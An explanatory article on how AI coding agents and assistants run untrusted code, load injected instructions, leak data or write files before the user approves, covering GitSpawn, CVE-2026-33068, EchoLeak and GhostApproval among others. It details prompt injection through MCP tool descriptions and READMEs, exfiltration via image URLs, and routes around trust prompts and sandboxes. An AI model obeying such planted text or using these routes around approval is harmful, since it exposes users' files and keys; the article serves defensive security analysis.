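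Checking every file in a large project for changes is slow, so Git has a performance setting that names a helper program to report which files have changed. Git starts the helper whenever it updates its own record of the files, including when an agent checks the project's status in the background. If a stranger wrote the project's Git settings, these checks run a program that the stranger chose.

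The helper runs with the developer's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Agents normally apply the sandbox and prompts to commands that come from the model, but here the agent's own code starts Git, so neither applies. Manifold told The Hacker News that the vulnerability was "not in the model, or in anything new" but in the "ordinary plumbing underneath".

An attack works only if the project arrives as a copied folder with its hidden Git folder intact, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or USB stick, or through a file-syncing service. Cloning a hostile project (copying it from a server using Git) does not trigger the flaw, and neither does fetching updates from it, because Git transfers the files and their history but not the original settings file. When a developer clones a project, Git writes a new settings file on the developer's machine.

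This rules out the most common way of getting code from strangers. But as paddo notes, people do give agents a client's archive or a colleague's folder, and they are probably less suspicious of those than of an unknown project on the internet. Every demonstration in Manifold's post used a zip archive.

Git's protections do not cover copied folders, which pass its ownership check. grith, a company that sells a security layer for coding agents, tested another protection from 2022, which restricts repositories hidden inside other projects. With Git 2.43.0, the attacker's helper ran whether or not that protection was on. The helper did not run only when the Git call blanked the setting that names it.

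The table shows how early the code ran in each agent and whether a fix existed on the day of publication.

| Agent | How early the code ran | State on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Before the trust prompt appeared | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | While Codex collected information about the project | Fixed in 0.131.0 of the command-line version |
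| Cursor | Without an approval prompt | Fixed |
| goose | When the user started a code review, before any contact with the model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | At the first keystroke | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Before the user had signed in | Open in 0.22.3 |

Manifold retested the four open findings that day and confirmed them. It also said it had found the same pattern in other agents that it did not name.

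The differences in timing matter less than they might seem to. A Grok Build user had pressed a key, but starting to type is not approval to run code. In goose, an open-source agent, the user had asked for a code review, but a cautious person might do that because they don't trust the code yet. In both goose and Qwen Code, the program ran before the model received any request, so the model's behaviour made no difference.

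Five of Manifold's reports were duplicates because either another researcher had reported the same flaw or the company already knew about it. For one of the two Claude Code findings, the other report had arrived the same day. If so many people found the flaw independently, attackers could presumably find it too.

The companies disagreed on how serious it was. GitHub gave the goose flaw a severity score of 7.0 out of 10, the only score for any of the eight when The Hacker News reported them. Alibaba accepted the report on Qwen Code. xAI closed the report on Grok Build as a duplicate of a July report it had already classed as "informative", a label for reports that need no security fix. The developers of Hermes Agent did not assess the report, although Manifold contacted them six times through five channels.

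Microsoft had also declined to call AutoRun a vulnerability, but it could argue that AutoRun worked as intended. That argument is hard to make for GitSpawn, because nobody designed these background queries to run a stranger's program.

### OpenAI's three CVEs and Cursor's worktree flaw

OpenAI published three CVE records of its own on the same day and credited three unrelated research groups. The first covers the same setting as GitSpawn. According to OpenAI's description in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, Codex automatically collected information about a project without disabling that setting, so an attacker's program could read, change or delete the user's files. The flaw affected the desktop and command-line versions of Codex, and OpenAI has fixed them all.

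The two other records cover different Git settings. CVE-2026-19590 concerns the setting for where Git looks for its own hooks, which work much like an agent's. CVE-2026-19593 concerns a setting that can make Git run a filter, a program that converts files as Git handles them. An agent that blocked only the setting in the first record would still have been exposed to the other two. paddo points out that Git has more settings of this kind, and that none of the three records appeared among the security advisories on Codex's project page.

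Three weeks earlier, on 10 August, Manifold had disclosed a separate flaw in the command-line agent from Cursor, a company best known for its AI code editor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the flaw was in a feature that gives the agent its own working copy of a project (a Git worktree) to keep it away from the files the developer is working on. A malicious project could use this feature to run any command before Cursor asked whether the developer trusted the folder. The command ran outside the sandbox even if the developer had turned it on.

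This attack needed only a cloned project, so it could reach many more people than GitSpawn, which needs a copied folder. Manifold reported it on 20 July, and three days later Cursor fixed the part that ran before the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as informative and published no advisory. The quick fix suggests that somebody at the company thought the problem mattered, but without an advisory, a team that installs updates by hand had no reason to hurry.

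### How the same Git query came back in Claude Code

Claude Code has the longest public record of this kind of flaw, partly because more researchers have examined it. The table lists the releases that changed this behaviour after the three 1.0 series fixes already described.

| Version or date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0.34, 5 November 2025 | Git's status query moved behind the trust prompt |
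| 2.0.71, by 16 December 2025 | Fixes for the remaining early Git queries and for project settings |
| 2.1.193, 25 June 2026 | Manifold found the startup behaviour present again |
| 2.1.196 | Fix for the setting that names a helper |
| 2.1.265, 8 September 2026 | Fix for filters in repositories nested inside the project |
| 22 and 30 October 2026 | Both forms of the cloud review command began checking trust first |

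Nizry, of the software company Sonar, found the original problem by logging every file that Claude Code opened and every program it started before the prompt, which included Git's status query. Anthropic delayed that query in version 2.0.34, but Nizry then examined version 2.0.50 and found five other Git queries still running before the prompt. They checked, for example, whether the folder was a Git project, where it had come from and which files had changed often.

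Most of these queries were harder to misuse, but for reasons that had little to do with security. For example, Git can start a program to display long output one page at a time, but only in an interactive terminal, and Claude Code collected the output instead. That kind of protection is lost if a developer changes how the agent calls Git. Nizry eventually found a setting that made one of the five queries start a program chosen by the project, and Anthropic fixed that as well.

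Six months later the startup behaviour was back, and the public accounts do not explain how. Somebody may have moved the old query earlier again, or a new feature may have added its own. paddo read the release notes for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt. Either mistake is easy to make in a program that changes several times a week. Running an automated version of Nizry's log before each release would catch both.

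paddo also tested version 2.1.259 with a project whose Git settings named a harmless script. The script did not run when Claude Code started, although it did run when paddo called Git directly in the same folder. This is good evidence that the fix works in the mode paddo used, which was a headless run, meaning a run with nobody present to answer a prompt. The test does not show whether Claude Code called Git safely or did not call it at all.

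The other open finding in Claude Code involved a command that sends a project to Anthropic's servers for review. In spring 2026 Anthropic added a version of it for scripts and automated build servers. Manifold reported on 15 July that the command let a project's Git settings start a program before the trust prompt, through a different setting from the one Anthropic had just dealt with. Anthropic already had an internal ticket for the problem and closed the report as a duplicate, but the flaw was still open six weeks later.

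On 22 October, Anthropic changed the script version of the command to require trust. In a terminal, it now prompts the user; elsewhere, it runs only if the script declares the folder trusted. Eight days later, the interactive version also began checking trust before running Git. Anthropic's release notes do not mention Manifold, but a command that requires trust first can no longer run a stranger's program before the prompt. Users can still turn off the new check.

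One more fix of the same type came between those two dates and the GitSpawn disclosure. Claude Code's own status checks had been running filters from repositories nested inside the project. *Claude Code v2.1.263 to v2.1.266 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the fix among about fifty changes in version 2.1.265.

### Postponing Git compared with filtering its settings

Developers have fixed these flaws in two ways. One is to postpone running Git until the user approves, as VS Code did to close its own bypass in 2021 and Claude Code did with the status query in 2.0.34. The other is to filter, which means still running Git early but overriding the dangerous settings each time. paddo concludes from Manifold's description that the fix in 2.1.196 was a filter, and grith likewise reports that Claude Code blanks the helper setting on every call.

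A filter has to handle every dangerous setting in every place where the agent calls Git. If an agent calls Git from twelve places and five settings can start a program, the developers have sixty combinations to cover. Each new call to Git adds five more, and the discovery of a sixth dangerous setting adds at least twelve. A developer working on a feature such as code review or a status line may not be thinking about the filter. If they forget it, the feature still works on every normal project, so ordinary tests still pass.

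This seems to be what happened with the cloud review command. According to paddo, Anthropic added it after the fixes that followed Nizry's report, and the command did not block all the settings it needed to. The review feature in goose had a similar gap. It already overrode a harmless Git setting that controls how unusual file names are printed, but it did not override the dangerous ones.

An agent's developers can reduce the work by sending every Git call through one shared function that applies the filter, so that new features use it too. They still have to keep the function's list of dangerous settings complete as Git changes. Git has no option to ignore a project's settings altogether, which would be simpler, partly because the same file holds information Git needs to read the repository, such as the storage format version.

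A project's settings can also mislead an agent that relies on Git's output, even if settings that start programs are blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic fixed a case in which a project's setting could make Git omit new files from its status report. The setting started no program, but Claude Code's automatic approval mode used the report and could wrongly treat the folder as having no unsaved changes.

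Postponing can be incomplete too, since version 2.0.34 moved one query and left five in place. But developers who postpone a step need to know only that Git can start other programs, not which settings make it do so. Postponement is also easier to test, because a tester can open a folder, leave the prompt unanswered and check whether any program has started. Anthropic has since postponed other startup work in this way. Since August 2026, certain project-defined helper commands and MCP servers have had to wait until the user trusts the folder.

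There is still a reasonable case for filtering, because an agent may need information from Git before it can prompt the user properly. If a developer starts the agent in a subfolder, the prompt should probably cover the whole project, and the agent can use Git to find where the project begins. It can also use Git to detect that a folder is a second working copy of a project the user has already trusted, which would save the user a repeated prompt.

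Starting a status query early can also save time. The query can take several seconds on a large project, and an early start means the agent can have the answer ready by the time the developer has read the prompt.

An agent can meet most of these needs without running Git. It can usually find the top folder by looking for Git's hidden folder itself, and it can read the current branch's name from a small text file. Neither step runs project code. The list of changed files is harder to get without Git, but the model doesn't need it until the developer makes a request. The agent can therefore ask Git for the list as soon as the developer gives approval, and Git can work while the developer types. Only someone who types very quickly or works on a very large project would notice a delay.

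A better argument for filtering is that it keeps protecting the user after the prompt. A developer who trusts a project enough to work on it may still expect the sandbox to contain whatever the project runs, but a helper that Git starts for the agent runs outside the sandbox. New repositories can also appear inside a trusted folder later, when someone unpacks an archive there. Postponing solves neither problem, because the user has already said yes. However, with the filter, developers who use their own file-monitoring helper lose its speed when the agent calls Git.

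The safest arrangement is therefore to postpone every Git call that can wait, filter the few that can't, and keep the filter on after the user approves the folder. Headless runs need a separate rule because nobody is there to approve the folder, so a postponed step would wait forever. The agent can refuse to run, as Claude Code's review command now does by default, or accept a declaration of trust from whoever wrote the script, though that declaration may predate the files in the folder by months.

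## Projects whose own files decide whether the prompt appears

Postponing risky steps until the user answers the trust prompt helps only if the prompt appears. Some tools have decided whether to show it by reading the project's own files, which is circular because the project's author wrote those files. This breaks independence, the condition that the content cannot influence whether or how the tool prompts the user.

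A project's files can suppress the approval prompt even if none of the project's code runs early. The tool may read a settings file as plain data, without starting any program, and then skip the prompt because of what the file contains. A log of programs started before the prompt, like the one Nizry kept for Claude Code, would show nothing unusual.

Anthropic published two advisories about flaws of this kind in Claude Code in spring 2026, about five weeks apart. Outside researchers had reported both.

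### The permission mode flaw of March 2026

CVE-2026-33068 is the flaw mentioned earlier, in which a project's choice of permission mode suppressed the trust prompt. The most permissive mode skips permission prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments such as virtual machines. NVD's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026) lists versions before 2.1.53 as affected. In those versions, the first session with a malicious project went like this:

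1. The user opens the folder for the first time.
2. Claude Code reads the user's settings and the project's settings.
3. The project's choice of permission mode replaces the user's.
4. Claude Code checks the mode to decide whether to show the trust prompt.
5. Because the mode is the most permissive one, no prompt appears.
6. The session starts in that mode.

Crosley (2026), in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust*, a blog post about both flaws, describes the fix as working out the mode after the decision about the prompt. The corrected sequence is:

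1. The user opens the folder for the first time.
2. Claude Code finds no earlier approval for the folder in the user's own records.
3. It shows the trust prompt.
4. The user answers yes.
5. Claude Code works out the permission mode, now taking the project's settings into account.
6. The session starts.

Crosley writes that the malicious settings file had already given the attacker control of the command line by the time the prompt should have appeared. NVD describes the flaw more cautiously, as making it easier for an attacker to get the agent to use its tools without the user's consent. GitHub scored the severity at 7.7 out of 10. *Repository settings can skip the workspace trust prompt*, a notice from Cantina, the security company that found the flaw, gives 8.8.

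The fix restored the prompt, but a project could still choose the most permissive mode once the user had said yes. Anthropic removed that option more than five months later. *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that version 2.1.257 of 1 September ignores this choice in a project's settings, so only the user or the user's organisation can make it.

### Trust borrowed from another folder

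The April flaw, CVE-2026-40068, came from an attempt to spare developers from answering the same trust prompt for each Git worktree of a project. Claude Code looked for a link to the main copy and applied the answer the user had given there.

OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) explains that Claude Code did not validate a file, inside the folder it was opening, that linked the folder to another project. An attacker could therefore make a malicious project pass for part of one the victim already trusted, and its hooks ran immediately, without an approval prompt. The victim had to clone the project and start Claude Code in it, and the attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder.

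Rapid7 lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.1.84. The first affected version came out after the March fix, so Anthropic introduced this circular decision after repairing an earlier one.

There is no public evidence that attackers used either flaw, but the official assessments were made very early. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) includes a rating of no exploitation that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made on 6 May, the day after NVD published the flaw. CISA gave the March flaw the same rating on the day NVD published it.

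Changing the order of steps would not have fixed the April flaw, because Claude Code had to read the link to find out which earlier answer applied before it could decide whether to ask. It could either stop sharing answers between working copies or confirm the link using something the attacker couldn't write. Git makes the second option possible because the main copy keeps its own list of its working copies, which a tool can check. Anthropic kept the convenience of applying one answer to all of a project's working copies.

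Crosley prefers the first option and would not let any folder inherit trust from another. Users would see a few more prompts, but an attacker could not gain trust by forging a link. The rule would also prevent a more common kind of inheritance, in which trusting a folder covers everything inside it. When Microsoft designed VS Code's trust prompt, it found that developers generally keep their projects in one main folder that they consider safe, so it let them trust that folder once. IBM offers the same choice in its coding agent, Bob.

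Inheritance by location does satisfy independence, because the user decides where to put a project and nothing inside the project can change that. But a stranger's project gets no prompt if the user saves it in a trusted folder, and an attacker could often guess the names of general-purpose folders. Crosley found 18 trusted locations on one computer, including one such folder. Claude Code now shows a prompt for a separate Git repository even if it is inside a trusted folder. That seems a good compromise, since a newly cloned repository often has a different author from the rest of the folder.

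### Reliance on untrusted inputs

Both flaws break the equation for independence, ask(c, s) = ask(c′, s), which lets the user's settings s affect whether the tool asks but not the unapproved content c. Let T be the set of folders the user has trusted, which is part of s, and let p be the folder the user opens. Leaving inheritance aside, a sound tool asks whenever p ∉ T. The two flawed versions had different tests:

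- **March**: ask only if p ∉ T and mode(c, s) is not the most permissive mode.
- **April**: ask only if main(c) ∉ T, where main(c) is the folder that the project's file gives as the main copy.

In both tests the decision depends on c, which the attacker controls.

MITRE classifies this mistake as *CWE-807*, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", which covers any protection that an untrusted person can bypass by changing an input it depends on. One of its examples is a medical records website that stores a cookie in the visitor's browser after a successful login and skips the login on later visits if the cookie is there. Visitors control their own browsers, so an attacker can add the cookie by hand, and the site will never run its login code, even though that code works correctly.

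The category also covers agent prompts other than trust prompts. GCVE lists a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, that let an attacker misrepresent which tool a request would use and so suppress the prompt for dangerous tools. GitHub filed the March flaw in Claude Code under CWE-807 too, but filed the April one under poor input validation and command injection.

MITRE advises developers to keep such records where outsiders can't change them and, if possible, to make the decision without outside input. Claude Code already followed the first part of this advice by storing trust decisions in the user's home folder. With the April flaw, an attacker could get around that protection without altering the records, by choosing which record Claude Code looked up.

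### Why layered settings invite the mistake

Many programs combine settings from several places and let more specific settings override more general ones. In Claude Code, an organisation's settings have the highest priority, followed by the command line, the user's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings and finally the user's general settings. This is sensible for most preferences, since a team's agreed model or writing style for a project should replace each member's usual one.

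The same rule is dangerous for safety settings, because it lets a stranger's project override the user's general settings. A developer who had chosen a cautious mode for every project could lose it by opening a folder with a less cautious setting. Anthropic similarly warns that in headless runs, where no trust prompt appears, an unfamiliar project's settings can turn hooks back on even if the user has turned them off in the general settings.

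The mistake is also easy to make. The function that combines the layers returns a single value for the mode, without indicating which layer it came from. A programmer who uses that value to decide whether to show the prompt may not realise that a stranger could have set it.

One remedy is to apply the strictest setting, so that a project can add approval prompts but not remove them. Suppose the modes run from 1, which requires approval for everything, to 5, which requires it for nothing. If the user's setting is 2 and the project's is 5, the usual rule, under which the project's setting overrides the user's, gives 5, while the strictest-setting rule gives 2. If the project's setting is 1, both rules give 1.

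Claude Code now treats project settings differently according to what they could do, as Anthropic describes:

| What the project's settings contain | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| A choice of one of the most permissive modes | Ignores it, even after approval |
| Rules that allow actions, access to extra folders, most environment variables | Waits until the user trusts the folder |
| Rules that forbid actions or require a question | Applies them at once |

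The case in the last row is usually safe, but a stricter setting can also have drawbacks. When a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, part of that review can run on a server. Some users may not want their commands sent there, even for a safety check. In November 2026 Anthropic stopped projects from turning the server's part back on after a user had turned it off.

### Whether a tool should read anything before approval

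Crosley proposes a simpler rule: a tool should read nothing inside a project until the user trusts that project. The decision about the prompt would depend only on the folder's location, the user's click and records kept outside the project. Crosley counts nine kinds of project content that Claude Code reads when it first loads a project, any of which could become the next way around the prompt. The rule would cover all nine and any that Anthropic adds later. Developers can easily test it by putting a marked file in a project and rejecting any version of the tool that opens the file before the user trusts the project.

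The main objection is that the user then has very little information on which to base a decision. A prompt that shows only the folder's name is enough for someone who knows who wrote the project, but someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar project may want to look at it because they don't know whether to trust it.

VS Code doesn't follow the strict rule, although Crosley presents it as the model. Its restricted mode disables only some of a project's settings, so the editor must read the settings before approval to apply the rest. Zed also starts every project in a restricted mode, partly so that users can review the project's settings and MCP servers before they decide whether to approve it.

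VS Code's designers first tried opening projects in restricted mode with a discreet notice, but people in their tests ignored it and thought they had broken the editor. Microsoft therefore released the feature in 2021 with a dialog that appeared as soon as the user opened a folder. The current default is closer to the original design, with restricted mode, a banner across the top of the window and no dialog. A user who overlooks the banner loses some features but stays protected, because VS Code keeps the project restricted unless the user chooses to trust it. In the March flaw, Claude Code in effect treated the lack of an answer as consent.

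The strict rule is right that a project's files should not decide whether the prompt appears, but it goes too far in banning all reading of them. A tool can scan a project without running any of it and list what it finds in the prompt, as Gemini CLI does, provided the result never changes whether the prompt appears. The prompt must appear even when the scan finds nothing dangerous, because otherwise an attacker only has to build a project that the scan misjudges. As a result, users must answer a prompt for many harmless projects.

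The parser that does this reading has to handle hostile files safely. It must not follow links out of the folder or contact the network, and it needs limits on size and time. If it crashes or runs out of time, the tool should still show the prompt, with a note that the list is incomplete.

The parser must also interpret each file exactly as the tool will later. If a file contains the same entry twice, and the parser uses the first while the tool uses the second, the user will approve one program and the tool will run another. Keeping the parser separate from the code that loads settings makes it safer but increases this risk. A good solution is to have one small parser turn the file into plain data, then use that same data for the prompt and, if the user approves, for the settings. Even then, the list covers only what the tool itself would start, not everything a package manager or build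 script might do, so a short list doesn't mean that a project is safe.

The display needs as much care, because some of its text comes from the attacker. Even if the tool itself writes the question, the buttons and the default answer, the items it lists can mislead. Microsoft warned in 2021 that attackers can use unusual Unicode characters to hide malicious code in text that looks normal. Since August 2026, Anthropic has rejected invisible characters in the names of plugin marketplaces, the catalogues users install extensions from.

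A long list can also hide an important entry. If a project lists 200 entries and the window has room for 20, most users will never see the one that starts a program. The prompt should put entries that start programs at the top and state how many there are. Anthropic has dealt with a related problem in Claude Code's other prompts. They no longer include an option to remember an answer when they can't display everything it would cover, and since October users can't approve a previously blocked action if the terminal is too short to show it in full.

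Developers can use the equation to test for independence by opening two projects at the same location, with the same user settings but different contents, and checking that the same question appears both times with the same buttons and default. Comparing an empty project with one configured for the most permissive mode would have caught the March flaw. Catching the April flaw would have required a project with a forged link to a trusted folder, so developers have to vary every file that the tool reads before it shows the prompt.

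## Text read, requests sent and files written before the user answers

In most of the flaws described so far, a stranger's program ran before the user had answered. Before the user answers, the model can also take instructions from a stranger's text, and the agent can send a network request or write a file to disk.

### Text that reaches the model

When an agent connects to an MCP server, it requests a description of each tool the server offers and adds the descriptions to the model's context, the text the model works from. *Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that whoever wrote the server also wrote those descriptions and can put instructions in them. The model may follow the instructions even if the user never approves any of the server's tools. The applications and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed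 a malicious instruction in one tool's description while using other tools.

Untrusted text can enter a model's prompt every time the application starts. *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how Claude launches the servers in its configuration, collects their tool definitions and inserts them into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types.

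A project's instruction files reach the model at the start of a session, and other text in the project reaches it when the agent reads the files. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reports that Cursor would follow instructions hidden in a project's README, its introductory file. In the mode where Cursor ran commands automatically, those instructions could bypass the user's list of commands that needed permission. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

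Text like this would be harmless to an ordinary program, whose code determines what counts as a command. A comment in a settings file stays a comment whatever it contains. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the README as one sequence of text, and must infer from the wording and its training which parts to obey. Training can make a model less likely to obey a stranger's text but can't guarantee that it won't, so a model with tools may act on text that a parser would ignore.

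Designers supply tool descriptions early because the model needs them for the first request and because fetching a list of tools appears to change nothing. MCP's safety principle requires the user's consent before the agent invokes a tool, which assumes that a tool can do no harm before it is invoked.

Approving each later call doesn't undo the effect of the text, because the user sees the call but not why the model proposed it. Trail of Bits notes that people tend to consult assistants about things they don't know well, so they are unlikely to spot a harmful addition to an unfamiliar command. The text can also affect calls to other servers, because the model reads the descriptions from all of them even though MCP keeps the servers apart. A user may therefore approve a call to a trusted server that the model is making because of instructions in another server's description.

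Some attacks involve no suspicious call for the user to refuse. In one of the company's examples, an engineer uses an assistant to review security alerts, and a hostile description could contain an instruction to leave some of them out. The engineer approves the legitimate request to fetch the alerts and then gets an incomplete answer. Requiring approval for each call still helps against cruder attacks, such as a command that openly sends a file to an unknown address, but refusing that command leaves the hostile text in the model's context for the rest of the session.

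No single fix has dealt with this problem. Trail of Bits advises users to review tool descriptions before allowing them into the model's context and to set up alerts for later changes. Claude Code has moved part of the process to after approval. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes the fix for CVE-2025-59536 as ensuring that a project's MCP servers cannot run before the user approves them. A server that isn't running can't supply tool descriptions, so the fix also keeps that text from the model until the user approves the server.

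Agreeing to start a server is different from agreeing to let its author instruct the model. A local server has to run before the agent can get its descriptions, so a user who wants to read them before the model does would have to answer twice, once to start the program and once to pass its text to the model. Most people would find the second question tedious for a server they had chosen themselves, but it makes more sense for servers that come with somebody else's project. Instruction files are easier to handle, because the agent can show them to the user as plain text and the model doesn't need them until the first request.

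### Requests that leave the machine

In 2025, opening a project in Claude Code could send the user's API key to a stranger. An API key is a secret that lets anyone who has it use a paid online service as the customer it belongs to. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, a project's settings could change the internet address that Claude Code used to reach the model. Claude Code read the setting and sent requests to that address before it showed the trust prompt, so the key could leak without anything from the project running.

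Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point found the flaw by recording Claude Code's network traffic. Claude Code sent several requests before they could answer the trust prompt. Besides the key, the requests seemed to include the names of files in the project and its recent commit messages, which are developers' notes on each change. They also found that an attacker with the key could read and change files that the victim's colleagues had stored in a shared workspace on Anthropic's service.

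GitHub scored the severity at 5.3 out of 10, while Rashidi lists it as 7.5. The lower score seems too low for a flaw that can expose a whole team's files, though some keys give access to workspaces with nothing valuable in them.

Claude Code sent these requests before the user had agreed to trust the project, yet the project could choose where they went. The requests prepared the session, presumably so that the first answer would come sooner. A developer could easily overlook the risk because the requests normally went to Anthropic, where the user already had an account.

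Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65 by postponing all network operations until the user accepts the trust prompt. It could instead have kept the early requests and ignored the address set by the project. That would have protected the key, but Claude Code would still have sent Anthropic file names and commit messages from a folder the user might then reject.

Assistants can also send requests while displaying an answer. To show an image from the internet, a chat window has to fetch it from a web address, and the address can contain information. If hostile text causes the model to put private data in the address, fetching the image sends the data to whoever receives the request.

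EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions, which Copilot could follow when it used the email to prepare an answer. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, programs such as Outlook and Teams fetched the attacker's image as soon as Copilot returned its answer, without the user clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for hostile instructions, its link filter and its list of permitted addresses.

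Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and NVD rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it in the hosted service and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about such attacks, called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks seen in a dozen other products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak from February 2024 in the same Copilot, where the stolen data was put in a link and sent only if the user clicked it. The user had a chance to refuse, but a poor one, because the data in the link was invisible. When a program loads an image automatically, the user has no chance to refuse.

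Designers load images and links automatically because people expect an answer to look like a web page. Email programs dealt with a similar problem years ago, and many don't load remote images until the reader asks, because senders use them to find out who has opened a message. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a leak of this kind in its business assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. A less drastic fix would be to show the full address and fetch nothing until the user clicks, but few people can tell what information a long address contains.

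An approval prompt in the user's own program can't stop a request sent from a company's servers. ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request that leaked data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. In such a service, the approval step has to run on the company's servers.

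### Files on disk before the answer

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, examined how six coding assistants write files. The tests used symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes that other file. Wiz made a project in which an apparently ordinary settings file was a link to a sensitive file outside the project folder. It then checked whether each assistant followed the link and what the assistant showed the user. Wiz found some version of the flaw in all six.

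Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, wrote to the file and then offered an "Undo" button. The model had identified the link in its reasoning but still made the change. This breaks the rule that approval comes first, because the button appears only after the file has changed.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, fixed the flaw in version 1.69.0 of the background component that runs Amazon Q in several code editors. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-12958 Detail* both describe the flaw as a missing check on where links lead. Neither mentions whether the assistant writes to a file before or after asking the user. The fix should keep Amazon Q's edits inside the project, but the assistant may still write there first and offer to undo the change later.

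According to Wiz, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity requested approval before writing, but their prompts showed the link instead of the file it pointed to. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as another program's configuration, while the prompt mentioned only an edit to a project setting. The user approved a change to one file and the assistant changed another, which breaks identity. Even a careful reader could not have detected this from the prompt.

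The official record for Cursor, NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, differs from Wiz's account, in which a user clicks "Accept". It explains that Cursor tried to work out where a link led before writing, to make sure the destination was inside the project. If Cursor couldn't work this out, it wrongly treated the failed check as a pass, used the original path and wrote without approval. Cursor may have behaved differently in different cases.

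The makers responded to Wiz's reports as follows:

| Assistant | Response | State on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Antigravity (Google) | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fixed in 1.19.6 |
| Cursor | Treated it as a vulnerability | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Claude Code | Rejected the report as outside its threat model | Warns about links before writing to sensitive files |
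| Augment | Acknowledged the report | No fix announced |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report | No fix announced |

A day later, Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, advised developers who use Augment or Windsurf to watch for updates.

Anthropic argued that the case was outside the threats it tries to prevent because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that a person can't meaningfully consent to an edit without knowing which file it will change. Wiz has the better argument about consent, because a prompt that names the wrong file misinforms the user, regardless of what trusting a folder should cover.

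The two companies also disagree about dates. Anthropic told Wiz that its warning about links came out in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Perhaps the first warning didn't cover every case. Wiz sells software that detects this kind of attack. Its study shows what each assistant could do, but doesn't measure how often it would happen.

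When an assistant writes a change to a file before asking for approval, the editor can display the change in place, the developer can run tests on it, and one review at the end replaces a dozen separate prompts. Developers can also usually restore an earlier version of the file. But writing first is as safe as asking first only if nothing uses the new version before the developer has looked at it.

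MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes a flaw in Cursor, which let its agent write files inside a project without approval. The agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, usually used for settings), but not to create one. Cursor's list of MCP servers is a dotfile, so if a project didn't have that file yet, hostile text could get the agent to create it. Cursor would then start whatever the file listed without the user having approved anything.

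Aim Labs found the flaw. According to its account, reported by SecurityWeek, Cursor wrote suggested edits to the server list straight to disk and acted on them before the user could accept or reject them. MITRE lists 1.3.9 as the fixed version.

Treating file creation as safer than editing is a good rule for protecting a developer's work from mistakes, because a new file overwrites nothing. The rule fails for files that another part of the program reads and acts on, because a new one can have just as much effect as a changed one.

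### Running likely steps early to save time

Some agents deliberately act before they get the go-ahead, because waiting is slow. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *TomasuLLM* that, across 212 published runs of long programming tasks, the agent's tools took an average of 9,315 seconds (about 2.6 hours) per run. Most of that time goes on steps such as building the software and running its tests, and the agent usually can't choose its next step until the current one finishes. Researchers have therefore tried letting agents guess the next step and start it early, a technique called speculative execution that processors have used for decades.

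*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pairs a slow model that makes the decisions with a fast one that guesses them. The system starts the guessed step before the slow model has decided, then uses the result if the slow model chooses the same step and discards it otherwise. In tests on chess, online shopping and web search, up to 55% of the guesses were right and the agents finished up to 20% sooner.

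They also calculated how much time the simplest version could save. Let p be the chance that a guess is right. Suppose that guesses arrive at an average rate α and real answers at a slower rate β, with random delays. Over a long task, the share of time saved approaches

p / (1 + p) × α / (α + β)

The first fraction is the share of steps already under way when the agent reaches them, and the second is the chance that a guess arrives before the real answer. If p is 0.55 and guesses arrive three times as fast as answers, the agent saves 0.355 × 0.75, or about 27%, of the time. Even instant and perfect guesses would save only half the time, because this version makes no new guess while it waits for a step it started early to finish.

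Later papers report similar time savings. The system in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) runs whole chains of guessed steps on an isolated copy of the environment, and it reduced waiting time by 18.59% on a set of telecom customer-service tasks. Yu and colleagues made coding agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three sets of programming tasks, cutting the time needed by roughly 21% to 26%.

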